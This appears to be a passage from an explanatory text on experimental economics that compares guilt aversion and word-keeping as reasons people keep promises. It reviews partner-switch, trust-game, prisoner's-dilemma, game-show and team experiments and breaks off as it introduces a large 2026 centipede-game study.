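When Ann promises Ben that she will cooperate, she leads him to expect it and also gives him her word. Under the guilt explanation, she later cooperates because he expects her to, and under the word-keeping explanation, she does so because she gave her word. An experiment that only compares players who can and cannot send messages won't show which explanation is right, because an ordinary promise both raises expectations and gives one's word.

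The two explanations make different predictions when one player promises to cooperate but the other doesn't expect it, or when the other expects cooperation without a promise. Suppose Ann either has a guilt sensitivity of 1 or feels that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 dollars.

| Has Ann promised Ben to cooperate? | How likely Ann thinks Ben considers her cooperation | Ann dislikes disappointing him | Ann dislikes breaking her word |
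|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Yes | 30% | Defects | Cooperates |
| No | 80% | Cooperates | Defects |
| No | 30% | Defects | Defects |

To separate the two motives, an experimenter needs players who have made a promise to someone who expects little of them, or players who have made no promise to someone who expects a lot.

### Switching partners after the promise

Vanberg found a way to produce high expectations without a promise. At a laboratory in Jena, 192 students played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. Each round went as follows:

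1. Two players exchanged short messages by computer, two each, without knowing which of them would make the decision.
2. The computer picked one of them as the decider, who faced the second player's choice from Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game. The decider could keep 14 euros and leave the other player, the recipient, with nothing, or roll the die for 10 euros and a five-in-six chance that the recipient got 12.
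3. In half of the pairs, the computer replaced the recipient with one from another pair.
4. Only the decider learned whether this had happened. Deciders with a new recipient could read that person's earlier conversation, and nearly all did.
5. The decider chose. The recipient guessed how likely the decider was to roll, and the decider guessed the recipient's guess.

Economists call this a dictator game, because one player decides alone. Recipients knew that they had a 50% chance of being paired with someone new, but not whether this had happened, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to rely on it either way.

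| Did the decider promise to roll? | Recipient | Decider's average estimate of the recipient's expectation | Deciders who rolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Same person | 80% | 73% |
| Yes | New, promised a roll by someone else | 76% | 54% |
| Yes | New, promised nothing | 62% | 52% |
| No | Same person | 60% | 52% |
| No | New, promised a roll by someone else | 70% | 54% |
| No | New, promised nothing | 58% | 56% |

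Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time for a new recipient who had received the same promise from someone else. They thought both recipients expected about the same of them. Deciders also thought that new recipients who had received a promise expected more than those who hadn't, but they rolled no more often for them. Vanberg concluded that changed expectations can't explain the effect of promises, and that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

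Deciders who had made no promise rolled about as often for the person they had talked to as for a stranger, so having talked to the recipient doesn't explain the result either.

Vanberg's evidence that promises matter is stronger than his evidence that expectations don't. Among deciders with new recipients, 54% (159 of 294) rolled for someone who had received a promise and 53% (48 of 90) for someone who hadn't. With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed an effect of about 12 percentage points. Deciders who thought more was expected of them were also more likely to roll, even after Vanberg controlled for promises. He noted that this could reflect the false consensus effect.

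People may keep a promise because they would feel guilty about breaking it, and Vanberg did not rule this out. The dispute is over whether that guilt comes from leaving the other person with a worse outcome than they expected or from violating an obligation to them.

### A promise needs a recipient

People may prefer to keep their word because they dislike making their own statements false, or because they feel they owe something to the person they promised. Vanberg's experiment favours the second explanation. The computer gave some deciders a new recipient before they chose. A decider who had written "I will roll" would still make that statement false by keeping the money. But among deciders with new recipients, those who had promised to roll did so no more often than those who hadn't.

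Two later trust experiments tested this by controlling whether promises were delivered. The first player could hand over $5, which became $19 for the second player to divide. Second players wrote a message and decided how much to return if it was delivered and how much if it was not. Promises affected what they returned only when the first player received them, which counts against the idea that people keep promises simply to be consistent.

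In the second of these experiments, some promises arrived only after the first player had decided whether to hand over the money. These promises couldn't have persuaded the first player to take the risk, but they still had some effect, though less than promises that arrived in time. People therefore don't treat a promise only as their half of a bargain. The experiments didn't measure expectations, and a promise that nobody receives can't raise them, so either guilt or an obligation to the recipient could explain these results.

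### Changing what the other player expects

The deciders in Vanberg's test ignored expectations that somebody else had raised, but people might still care about expectations they raised themselves. Ederer and Stremitzer tested this in *Promises and Expectations* (2014, published in a journal in 2017) by keeping the promise and the partner fixed while changing how much the partner could expect.

One example is a merchant who promises to ship goods through a canal that political tension may close. The customer expects less when closure is likely. If the canal turns out to be open, the merchant can keep the promise whether closure had been likely or not, and the only difference is how much the customer was counting on it.

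In the experiment, 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a trust game in which the second player could write to the first. The first player then decided whether to continue or to stop, in which case each player got 2 dollars. If the game continued, a random device determined whether the second player could share any money. The chance was five in six with a reliable device and one in six with an unreliable one. Second players chose an amount for each device, assuming they could share. They could give the first player 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 dollars, and every 3 dollars they gave cost them 1 dollar.

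Second players who had promised to share gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. The device's reliability had no significant effect on how much was given by those who had written something other than a promise, or nothing, although they too believed that their partners expected much less when it was unreliable.

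Ederer and Stremitzer concluded that promise-keeping is lexicographic, meaning that people apply one criterion before turning to the next. A player first considers whether she has made the other person a promise. If she has, she feels guilty in proportion to how far she falls short of that person's expectations. If she hasn't, those expectations don't matter to her. A formula for this multiplies the guilt term by 1 if she has promised and by 0 if she hasn't. Ann would then cooperate only in the first row of the table above, where she has promised and Ben is counting on her.

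This account fits Vanberg's result, because his deciders had made no promises to their new recipients. It also fits an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues in which nobody had made a promise. They told players what their partners expected and found no significant link between those expectations and how much the players gave.

But the effect Ederer and Stremitzer found is too small for guilt about expectations to be the main reason people kept these promises. From their figures, second players who had promised thought their partners expected about $7.20 on average with the reliable device and $1.30 with the unreliable one. Expectations were almost $6 lower with the unreliable device, but gifts were only 60 cents lower. Under the simple guilt formula, a second player with a guilt sensitivity above one third gives what she thinks her partner expects, because each dollar she gives up spares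 the partner $3 of disappointment. With the unreliable device she would give about $1.30, but the average gift was five times that.

Generosity accounts for some of the difference, since players who had not promised gave about $4.60 on average. Fear of blame may also contribute, because partners learned at the end whether the second player had been able to share. Players may also dislike breaking their word for reasons that have little to do with expectations.

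### Varying both at once

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied promises and expectations in a single experiment. They repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome but told players, after they had exchanged messages, that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. A recipient has more reason to count on a promise when the person who made it will probably be the decider. Recipients expected more when a switch was unlikely (74% against 55%), and deciders anticipated this (80% against 66%).

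| Deciders who had promised to roll | 25% chance of a switch (high expectations) | 75% chance of a switch (low expectations) |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipient | 51% rolled | 58% rolled |
| New recipient, promised a roll by someone else | 47% rolled | 28% rolled |
| New recipient, promised nothing | 24% rolled | 27% rolled |

Deciders kept promises to their own recipients no more often when expectations were high, so Ederer and Stremitzer's result did not replicate. When a switch was likely, deciders kept 58% of their own promises but acted on only 28% of other people's, which replicated Vanberg's result. When a switch was unlikely, the difference was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant.

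Higher expectations did matter to deciders with new recipients, to whom they had promised nothing. These deciders rolled for 47% of recipients with high expectations and 28% of those with low ones. The lexicographic account predicts the reverse, that expectations should matter only to people who made the promise themselves. These comparisons are fragile because the groups with rates of 47% and 24% contain only 47 and 21 decisions, and the word-keeping effect at the 75% chance appeared only in the last four of the eight rounds.

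### Promises and agreements

The results may also conflict because the experiments studied different kinds of promise. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, only the second player promised, and the first player could not answer. Vanberg's players wrote back and forth before either knew who would decide, so both could promise. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021) argued in *Promises and Partner-Switch* that two players who each promise to roll have made an informal agreement. On this reading, Vanberg showed that people honour agreements, but not whether they feel bound by a one-sided promise.

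To find out, they added Vanberg's switch to the original trust game, with a single message from the second player to the first. If the first player relied on their partner, there was a 50% chance that the partner was then replaced without the first player knowing. The 226 students, again in Rome, played ten rounds.

| Second players who had promised to roll | Estimate of the first player's expectation | Rolled |
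|---|---|---|
| Same first player | 70% | 74% |
| New first player, promised a roll by someone else | 67% | 70% |
| New first player, promised nothing | 54% | 59% |

These results are the opposite of Vanberg's. Second players kept other people's promises almost as often as their own, which does not support a separate wish to keep one's own word. They rolled less often for someone who had received no promise and expected less, which supports the explanation that people keep promises out of guilt about disappointing expectations.

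Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that people can attend to only a few motives at a time, and that Vanberg's game introduces motives that draw attention away from guilt. One is the wish to honour an agreement. Another is reciprocity, since a decider may want to roll for someone who would have rolled for her. Neither motive arises in the trust game, where the first player never has the chance to roll.

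Another difference between the games could also favour the guilt explanation. Every first player whom a second player faced in the trust game had given up a sure payment in the hope that the second player would roll, while recipients in Vanberg's game risked nothing. Someone who takes such a risk because of a promise may seem to deserve a return, whoever made the promise.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues also acknowledge that the students in Jena and Rome may follow different norms. Nationality can't be the whole explanation, because students in Rome kept their own promises far more often than other people's when they played Vanberg's game with a 75% chance of a switch. Different kinds of people may also have made promises in each experiment, since 47% of messages in the trust game contained a promise, compared with 79% in Jena.

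In a 2020 draft, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa noted that Vanberg's game can't produce a truly one-sided promise. If Ben could have made Ann a promise in return but didn't, she learns something from his silence that she wouldn't if he had no way to reply.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Promises or Agreements?*, tested the idea of an agreement inside Vanberg's game. They sorted 768 conversations by who had promised. When the decider kept the same recipient, the rates were these:

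| Who had promised to roll | Decisions | Deciders who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 198 | 59% |
| Only the decider | 42 | 43% |
| Only the recipient | 47 | 34% |
| Neither | 97 | 25% |

Players were more likely to keep a promise when the other player had also made one. Those whose promise went unanswered did not cooperate significantly more often than those who made no promise (43% versus 25%). That gap is not small, though, and with only 42 unanswered promises, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

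Deciders who had made an agreement and then got a new recipient rolled 40% of the time, even though the new recipient had also made an agreement with someone else. Reciprocity alone would not explain the drop from 59%, because the new recipient had also promised to roll and so seemed just as likely to have rolled for the decider. Deciders appear to have felt bound to the particular person they had made the agreement with.

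### Promises within and between groups

People's reasons for keeping a promise may also depend on whom they promised. Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2023), in *A stranger in a strange land*, randomly assigned 384 students in Rome to a red or blue group and had them play Vanberg's game. Even this meaningless label made people more generous to their own group. Deciders with new recipients rolled for 50% of those who shared their colour and 40% of those who didn't.

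Among pairs without a mutual promise, deciders rolled 39% of the time for their own colour and 28% for the other. Mutual promises removed this difference. When both players had promised and the partner stayed the same, the rates were 69% and 68%.

Charness and colleagues then compared these rates with those of deciders who, like their new recipients, had exchanged promises with someone else. When the players had different colours, deciders kept 68% of their own promises and rolled for 53% of new recipients. When they had the same colour, both figures were 69%. The recipients' expectations were about equal in all of these cases. Charness and colleagues inferred that people keep promises to outsiders because they have given their word, and to members of their own group because they don't want to let them down.

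If this is right, both explanations are correct for different relationships, and the promise itself matters most to strangers who feel no connection. But the inference is based on groups of 77 new recipients for each colour combination. When the new recipient shared the decider's colour but had talked to someone of the other colour, the rate was 59%, compared with 69% for the deciders' own promises. Simple guilt would not predict this drop if the recipient expected just as much, but the difference was not significant, and such small samples can't show whether it is real.

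Social norms are a third possible explanation. In a separate survey, 53 people rated how appropriate each choice was on a scale from −1 to 1. Breaking a promise to someone of one's own colour scored −0.39, and breaking one to someone of the other colour scored +0.25. But deciders were equally likely to keep both kinds of promise, so a shared view of what is acceptable doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

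### A promise on a printed sheet

If breaking one's word is unpleasant in itself, "I promise to choose Roll" should bind a player whether she wrote it or picked it from a list. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) tested this in *Broken Promises*, using their original trust game. Each second player received a sheet printed with that sentence and a blank sheet, and sent one of them to the first player. The results for 48 pairs appear below beside those of the earlier sessions, some without messages and some in which players could write whatever they liked.

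| | No messages | Printed promise or blank sheet | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First players who relied on the second | 56% | 52% | 74% |
| Second players who rolled | 44% | 58% | 67% |
| Pairs in which both did so | 25% | 29% | 50% |

The printed promise hardly affected first players. Those who received one guessed that 50% of second players would roll, about the same as those who received a blank sheet. First players who received a promise in the sender's own words guessed 66%. Of these, 92% relied on the sender, compared with 56% of those who received a printed promise.

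The guilt explanation accounts for this easily. Printed promises did not raise expectations, so breaking one caused little disappointment. But the explanation could have accounted for the opposite result just as easily, because it doesn't specify which messages people will believe. Its one firm prediction is that second players who think more is expected of them will roll more often. This held strongly for free messages but only weakly for printed ones.

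If people dislike lying by a fixed amount, they should keep printed promises as often as their own. Second players kept 61% of printed promises and 75% of their own, but the difference is not statistically significant. Charness and Dufwenberg reported that equal rates were the only prediction of the word-keeping view they could not reject.

The comparison may even understate how binding a printed promise is. Sending one took no thought, and 85% of the second players who could send one did, whereas only 57% of those who wrote freely made a promise. The printed promises therefore probably came from a wider range of people, including some who never meant to keep them. Among all second players who could send a printed promise, 52% sent one and kept it, compared with 43% of those who wrote freely.

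The printed promise thus failed mainly because listeners didn't trust it. That is a problem for a simple word-keeping theory, in which listeners should know that the sender feels bound. It is less of a problem if listeners underestimate how many people dislike breaking their word. The instructions may have encouraged the distrust by stating in writing that the promise was not binding. In the earlier sessions, the experimenters had usually said this only when someone asked.

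After Vanberg's result and their own, Charness and Dufwenberg gave lying aversion more weight than they had in 2006. They wrote that lying aversion and guilt aversion each describe an important motive, "with neither explanation providing the whole picture".

### When both players have to decide

In all of these games, one player's final choice settles the outcome, and that player can't be cheated. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Ben choose at the same time, and each may lose by keeping a promise that the other breaks.

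Vanberg's game is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than the trust game is, because both players can promise before they know who will decide. The stakes are similar too. When a decider breaks a promise, the decider gains 4 and the recipient loses 10 on average, while Ann gains 4 and Ben loses 8 if she breaks hers. The evidence that people feel bound by mutual promises is therefore more relevant to Ann and Ben than the evidence from one-sided promises, which favours guilt as the explanation.

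But a decider who rolls for a recipient knows exactly what rolling costs her, while Ann doesn't know what cooperating will cost her. Doubts about a partner can unravel conditional promises, as in the simplified word-keeping model. Suppose that 73% of people would keep an agreement with a partner who is certain to keep it too, which is the rate at which Vanberg's deciders kept their promises. Suppose also that the cost of breaking the agreement varies evenly across people, from nothing to about 15 dollars, and that a player bears it only if the partner cooperates.

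If Ann expects 73% of people to cooperate, she keeps her word only if her cost of breaking it is at least about 5.50, and only 63% of people have a cost that high. If she expects 63% to cooperate, only 57% have a high enough cost, then 53%, and so on down to zero. People who would mostly keep their promises when they decide alone could therefore fail to cooperate at all when each depends on the other. The example exaggerates this decline, because about half of Vanberg's deciders rolled without having promised their recipient anything. If some of them would also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma whatever they expected, the decline would stop well above zero.

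The difference between the games can be large when promises are ready-made. Most second players in the trust game kept their promises, while nine in ten senders in Charness's Barcelona prisoner's dilemma broke theirs. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the wording, since "I intend to play" is weaker than "I promise". But a Barcelona sender who expected the receiver to defect had a reason to break her word that no second player in the trust game had.

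The prisoner's dilemma could also make promises more binding in one respect, because Ben can work out from his own earnings that Ann defected. If Ann fears blame as well as guilt, this gives her more reason to cooperate. In Vanberg's game, as in the original trust game, the die hid the decider's choice from the recipient.

None of these experiments switched partners in a prisoner's dilemma, though the method would work there. After an exchange of promises, the computer could give Ann a new partner who had exchanged promises with someone else, and tell only Ann. The new partner would expect as much of her as Ben did and would be about as likely to cooperate, so her guilt about letting him down and her fear of being cheated would stay the same. If she cooperated less often than with Ben, the most likely reason would be that she had made her promise to Ben.

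## Do promises change behaviour or show who would cooperate anyway?

When people are free to promise or not, those who promise usually cooperate more. In Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game, second players who promised to roll, the cooperative choice, did so more than twice as often as those who didn't promise. But people who already meant to cooperate may have been more willing to promise, which social scientists call a selection problem.

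Suppose that 60 people in 100 will cooperate and 40 will defect, whatever anyone says. If 50 of the cooperators and 10 of the defectors promise to cooperate, then 83% of those who promise will cooperate, compared with 25% of those who don't, even though the promises changed nobody's choice. The overall rate of cooperation is 60% with or without promises. To find out whether promises change behaviour, an experimenter therefore has to compare the overall cooperation rate of people who are allowed to promise with that of similar people who are not. The partner-switching experiments show whom promisers feel bound to, but not what they would have done if they had made no promise.

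In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise can raise cooperation even if it has no effect on the person who makes it, because the other player responds to it. Suppose 60% of people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if they are at least 70% sure their partner will, and the rest are selfish. Without talk, nobody can be more than 60% sure, so everyone defects. If 90% of the conditional cooperators but only 25% of the selfish people promise to cooperate, conditional cooperators make up 84% of those who promise. That is enough for them to cooperate after an exchange of promises, and the cooperation rate rises from zero to about 35%. This requires most selfish people not to make false promises that would benefit them, whereas purely selfish players would make them. In a trust game, the second player doesn't have to worry about what the partner will choose, so a promise can make that player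 more trustworthy only by affecting the person who makes it.

### The same game with and without promises

*The sources of the communication gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tested this with Ann and Ben's payoffs, paid in euros. At the University of Amsterdam, 334 people played once with a partner who had waited in a different room. Every pair met face to face, but the timing and rules of the meeting varied. The table leaves out pairs that broke the rules and pairs of friends.

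| Meeting between the partners | Players | Cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated | Average estimate of the partner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds in silence, after choosing | 56 | 21% | 4% | 38% |
| 10 seconds in silence, before choosing | 74 | 24% | 8% | 37% |
| 2 minutes of talk without promises, before choosing | 72 | 43% | 22% | 55% |
| 2 minutes of free talk, before choosing | 74 | 77% | 68% | 70% |

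Members of the first group knew when they chose that they would meet their partner afterwards, so this group controls for concern about reputation. Seeing the partner beforehand made no significant difference. Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey found in 1999 that it did, but their anonymous players never met, so He and colleagues think concern about reputation explains the earlier result.

Players in the third group could not promise to cooperate, even if they meant it, or say anything else that one of the two choices would make a lie. They could still discuss the game, fairness or their studies, which makes this a better comparison than the earlier experiments that allowed only talk about an unrelated topic.

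In the free-talk group, 61 of the 74 players promised to cooperate, and 54 of them (89%) did. Only 3 of the 13 who made no promise cooperated. This difference can't be entirely due to cooperative players being more likely to promise. If promises had no effect, about 43% of the free-talk group would have cooperated, as in the group that could not promise. Even if all of those cooperators had been among the 61 promisers, only 52% of the promisers would have cooperated.

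A separate test of the players' generosity also counts against selection. After the game, players made 24 choices about how to divide money between themselves and someone else, and He and colleagues used these to class them as selfish or social. Among players who chose before meeting, social players were 41 percentage points more likely to cooperate than selfish ones, after controlling for other characteristics. But 86% of selfish players promised to cooperate, compared with 74% of social ones, whereas social players should have promised more often if promises only revealed who was already generous. Selfish players kept 84% of their promises, and social players kept all of theirs.

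### Dividing the gain between recognition and commitment

He and colleagues attribute 74% of the 56-point gap between the first and last groups to type recognition, in which players judge whether their partner is likely to cooperate and respond accordingly. They attribute the other 26% to commitment, the reluctance to break a promise one has made.

They based this division on players' estimates of how likely their partner was to cooperate. In the three groups that could not make promises, they calculated how often players cooperated at each level of confidence. Players who were almost sure their partner would defect hardly ever cooperated, while nearly all of those who were very confident their partner would cooperate did so. The pattern was much the same in all three groups.

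He and colleagues then used this pattern to predict what each player in the free-talk group would have done without being able to promise. Suppose Ann thinks Ben is 80% likely to cooperate, and 70% of players with that level of confidence cooperated in the other groups. Her predicted chance of cooperating is then 70%. These predictions averaged 62.4% for the free-talk group, 14.6 points below the actual rate of 77%. He and colleagues attribute this difference to commitment, because the players' confidence in their partners doesn't explain it. That confidence accounts for the remaining 41.4 points, or 74% of the increase.

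Promises matter more than the 74% might imply. The silent meeting added 3 points, talk without promises added 19, and permission to promise added 34, so forbidding promises would remove about 61% of the gain. Only about 15 of the 34 points from permission to promise count as commitment under this method. The other 19 count as type recognition because hearing a promise also makes a player more confident in the partner.

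Type recognition is therefore a very broad label here. Ann may judge from Ben's face that he is honest, or she may know only that most people keep their promises. In the second case, she is relying on his reluctance to break his word, but the method still counts her increased confidence as recognition.

Other results from the experiment suggest that players could not read each other well without promises. In the group that could talk but not promise, 58% of pairs made the same choice, which was not significantly different from the 51% expected by chance. Players gave partners who cooperated an average estimate 16 points higher than partners who defected, a gap that was only marginally significant. When players could talk freely, 82% of pairs made the same choice, against 65% expected by chance, and the gap in estimates rose to 37 points. Frank's theory would predict this improvement.

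Promises also corrected the players' tendency to overestimate cooperation. Groups that could not promise expected at least 12 points more cooperation than they got, whereas the free-talk group expected 7 points less.

### How far the 74% can be trusted

He and colleagues assigned the rules of the meeting at random by session, but not the players' beliefs. A confident player may differ from a doubtful one in other ways, for instance by being more generous, so something other than confidence may make her cooperate. The players' choices may also have shaped their beliefs, as in the false consensus effect, because every group except the first gave the estimates used in the calculation after choosing. He and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

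If this happened, the method would understate the effect of commitment. Suppose Ann cooperates only because she has given her word, and then assumes that Ben has done the same. Because her estimate is high, the method would attribute her cooperation to recognition.

He et al. reply that the players' estimates partly predicted what their partners did, which would not happen if the estimates merely reflected the players' own choices. That reply is weak for the free-talk group, where partners made the same choice 82% of the time, so even estimates based only on a player's own choice would usually have been right.

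The players were not paid for accurate estimates, because they might have used the payments to insure themselves against a bad result in the game. But unpaid players may answer carelessly, which would make confidence seem less closely related to cooperation than it is. The method would then credit too much to commitment. The 26% could be too high or too low. The prediction also uses players who could not promise, whose average estimates were between 37% and 55%, to infer how people behave when they are much more confident.

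Even the 14.6 points may not all come from a wish to keep one's word. After an exchange of promises, Ann may also cooperate more because she would feel guilty about disappointing Ben, or because she feels she owes him for his promise. Partners usually either both promised or both did not, so He and colleagues could not separate the effect of making a promise from that of receiving one.

Some comparisons are affected more than others by the 29 of 167 pairs that He and colleagues excluded. In the group that met silently before choosing, they dropped one pair that talked, eight that signalled with their hands and three that exchanged identity cards as security. In the group that could talk but not promise, they dropped 13 pairs that admitted promising anyway. The other four excluded pairs were friends. With everyone included, the four cooperation rates are 21%, 33%, 40% and 79%. The overall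 gap hardly changes, but the gain from talk without promises shrinks from 19 points to 7, mainly because many of the pairs that signalled or swapped cards cooperated.

Pairs that broke the rule against promising did not cooperate more than pairs that obeyed it. The rates with and without exclusions imply that about 9 of the 28 people excluded from the group forbidden to promise cooperated, or 32%, compared with 43% of those who remained. All but two of the 28 came from pairs that had admitted to a promise. Forbidden promises may feel less binding, and people who ignore an experimenter's rule may also be more likely to break their word. Whatever the reason, these promises did not raise cooperation to the 89% rate among players who were allowed to promise.

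The published version, *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (2017), keeps the main conclusion, but its abstract is more cautious. It describes commitment as "an important factor" and attributes the largest part of the increase to "type detection", without giving percentages. The 74% and 26% figures come from the 2015 working paper.

### Promises that never arrived

Ismayilov and Potters (2015) reached a different conclusion using a trust game in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* They asked whether people keep promises to be consistent with themselves or because someone has received the promise. Second players wrote messages, but the experimenters delivered only some of them. Second players who had made a promise were more trustworthy than those who had not, even when their message was not delivered.

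This looked like evidence that people want to be consistent. An earlier version of the paper, *Promises as commitments*, concluded that a promise has a commitment value that doesn't depend on its effect on the other player. It also reported that second players were more trustworthy when their message was delivered, whether or not it contained a promise.

Ismayilov and Potters then added a group that could send messages but not promises. If promises made people more trustworthy, this group should have been less trustworthy on average, but it was not. They concluded that promises do not make people trustworthy and that cooperators are more likely to send them, although their results had supported the opposite conclusion before they added this group.

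In Amsterdam, by contrast, forbidding promises lowered cooperation from 77% to 43%. One reason may be that a promise in the prisoner's dilemma also makes the partner more willing to cooperate, and He and colleagues estimate that more than half of the 34-point drop came from this effect. The Amsterdam players also talked face to face, which may make a promise harder to break than a written one. A trust game experiment can also miss a moderate effect, so finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding a large one.

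### Promises that the other player asks for

If making a promise changes people's behaviour, then getting more people to promise should increase cooperation. If promises only show who would cooperate anyway, asking for them will produce more promises but no more cooperation. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, tested this in Amsterdam with Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game. In one version only the second player could write a message, and in the other the first player wrote first and the second player replied.

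When first players could write, 73% of them asked the second player to roll or to promise to do so.

| | First player could not write | First player asked | First player could write but didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 30 | 61 | 23 |
| Second players who promised to roll | 70% | 95% | 61% |
| First players who relied on such a promise | 67% | 86% | 50% |
| Promises kept | 57% | 50% | 43% |
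| All second players who rolled | 50% | 49% | 30% |

Asking for promises produced many more of them, and first players trusted them more, but second players rolled no more often than when nobody could ask. Second players who had been asked also thought more was expected of them, with an average estimate of 66% compared with 53% when the first player couldn't write. This is a problem for the guilt explanation as well, because higher expectations should have made them more likely to roll.

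First players did not gain by trusting the promises they had asked for. They earned 10 euros on average when the second player rolled, and second players kept half of these promises, so trusting one earned them about 5 euros on average, the same as staying out.

Still, the experiment was too small to settle the question. Asking raised the share of second players who promised by 25 percentage points. If each extra promise had raised that person's chance of rolling from 33% (the rate among people in the first column who made no promise) to 57% (the rate among volunteers there), the overall rate would have risen by only 6 points. Ismayilov and Potters calculate that they would have needed more than 700 pairs to detect a difference of this size.

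Researchers also tested whether people feel freer to break a promise they were asked to make. Among second players who thought the same amount was expected of them, the odds of keeping a requested promise were about half those for a volunteered one, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant.

First players who didn't ask for a promise had less success. Nine of their partners made no promise, and only one of the nine rolled. The first players who didn't ask were more sceptical to begin with, and 65% of them stayed out. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that second players saw the lack of a request as a sign of mistrust and responded by being untrustworthy. With only nine people, this result could easily be chance.

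### Promises on television

Television game shows provide evidence on promises made when the prizes are much larger than a laboratory can pay. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven studied a Dutch show in *Promises and cooperation* (2010). As Ismayilov and Potters describe it, two contestants gave short speeches before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Some volunteered a promise to share the prize, and the host sometimes asked the others for one. Only the volunteered promises predicted sharing.

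Belot and colleagues suggest that breaking a promise feels less wrong to someone who was pushed into making it. Selection would produce the same pattern. The host asked only contestants who had not volunteered a promise, so that group lacked many of the most willing people. Refusing to promise on television would also be awkward, and if nearly everyone agrees when asked, their answers do little to show who will cooperate. In the trust game, 95% of second players promised when asked.

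Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler studied the British show *Golden Balls* in *Split or Steal?* (2012). At the end of each episode, two contestants talked, then each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Contestants who promised to split were more likely to do so. But van den Assem and colleagues found little sign that contestants were more likely to cooperate when they could expect their opponent to cooperate.

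He and colleagues point out that neither television study found a correlation between the two contestants' choices, whereas partners in Amsterdam often made the same choice after free talk. The payoffs may explain this. Suppose Ann and Ben play for a jackpot of 16 dollars. If Ben splits, Ann gets 8 more by stealing than by splitting. If he steals, she gets nothing either way. So the more she trusts him, the more she expects to gain by stealing, which may cancel out any wish to repay his cooperation. In their usual game, she gains 4 by defecting whatever she expects Ben to do. Television contestants also know that friends, colleagues and strangers will see them if they break their word, so they may keep it for reasons that don't apply in an anonymous experiment.

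The wording of a promise also helps predict whether a player will cooperate. Uyanga Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder returned to *Golden Balls* in *Malleable Lies* (2019). They reasoned that people who plan to steal but dislike lying will prefer statements that they can later interpret as true. A player who says "I want to split" or "I'll split if you do" and then steals can claim afterwards that she did want to split, or that she doubted the other player would, whereas "I will split" allows no such excuse. Contestants who made these implicit or conditional statements were less likely to split than those who promised outright.

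This finding explains how a promise can identify cooperators even though anyone can make one without penalty. If some defectors would rather be evasive than lie, an outright promise is a better sign of cooperation. Both explanations are then partly right, because people reveal their intentions only if breaking a promise bothers them.

In the Amsterdam experiment, however, vague wording was not a warning sign. Coders disagreed about whether 12 players had really promised, and 11 of those 12 cooperated. The players had only two minutes to talk in private, and perhaps less reason to choose their words carefully than contestants who expected to appear on television.

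### Teams that promise and don't deliver

If a promise only reveals a fixed disposition, it should not matter whether the person making it decides alone or with a teammate. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2017) compared individuals with teams of two in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game. Each individual or team played five rounds against different opponents at Ohio State University. Teammates had to agree on their message and choice in a private online chat, and each earned as much as an individual would.

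| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that promised to roll | 73% | 78% |
| Second players who rolled, without messages | 26% | 21% |
| Second players who rolled, with messages | 45% | 26% |
| First players who relied on the second, without messages | 50% | 30% |
| First players who relied on the second, with messages | 64% | 53% |

Without messages, teams and individuals were about equally trustworthy. Messages made individuals significantly more trustworthy, but not teams. First players did not anticipate this and trusted teams' promises. Relying on a promise earned them $3.20 on average if it came from a team and $5.50 if it came from an individual, compared with $5 for staying out.

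In the private chats, 37 of 40 teams decided what to do before they decided what to write. Teams that did not roll had promised to roll 75% of the time, compared with 84% for teams that did, so a promise barely indicated whether a team would roll. One team agreed not to roll and then agreed to tell the first players that it would. In another, one member wondered whether this made them a bad person and planned to spend the money on lunch, and the other replied that it was "worth the guilt".

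Teammates mentioned guilt or feeling bad in 24% of cases where they broke a promise and in 16% of cases where they kept the money without having promised. Some therefore felt bad about breaking a promise, but this rarely changed what they did. Among teams that promised and rolled, the most common reason was concern for the other players (41%). Only 18% gave a reason connected with what they had written.

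Nielsen and colleagues relate this to an explanation that Chester Insko and colleagues gave in 1993, after finding that communication raised cooperation between individuals in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas but not between groups. Insko and colleagues proposed that group members support each other in acting selfishly, which helps them resist norms such as fairness and reciprocity. In the published version, Nielsen and colleagues added teams whose members could not talk to each other, and these teams kept their promises more often than individuals did. So being able to discuss the decision with a teammate, rather than simply being on a team, made people break promises.

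If promises only showed who would cooperate anyway, letting individuals send messages would not make them more trustworthy on average, and letting them discuss their choice with a teammate would not remove that increase. The results suggest that promises put pressure on the people who make them, but that a sympathetic teammate can relieve it. It is harder to tell whether individuals, like teams, decide what to do before they promise, because nobody can read the thoughts of a person playing alone.

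### Requiring everyone to promise

The largest of these experiments gave some participants no choice about whether to promise, so that the researchers could separate people who choose to promise from everyone else. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) recruited 3,003 people in the United States to play an online game. They used a centipede game, in which players take turns to stop the game or let it continue, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

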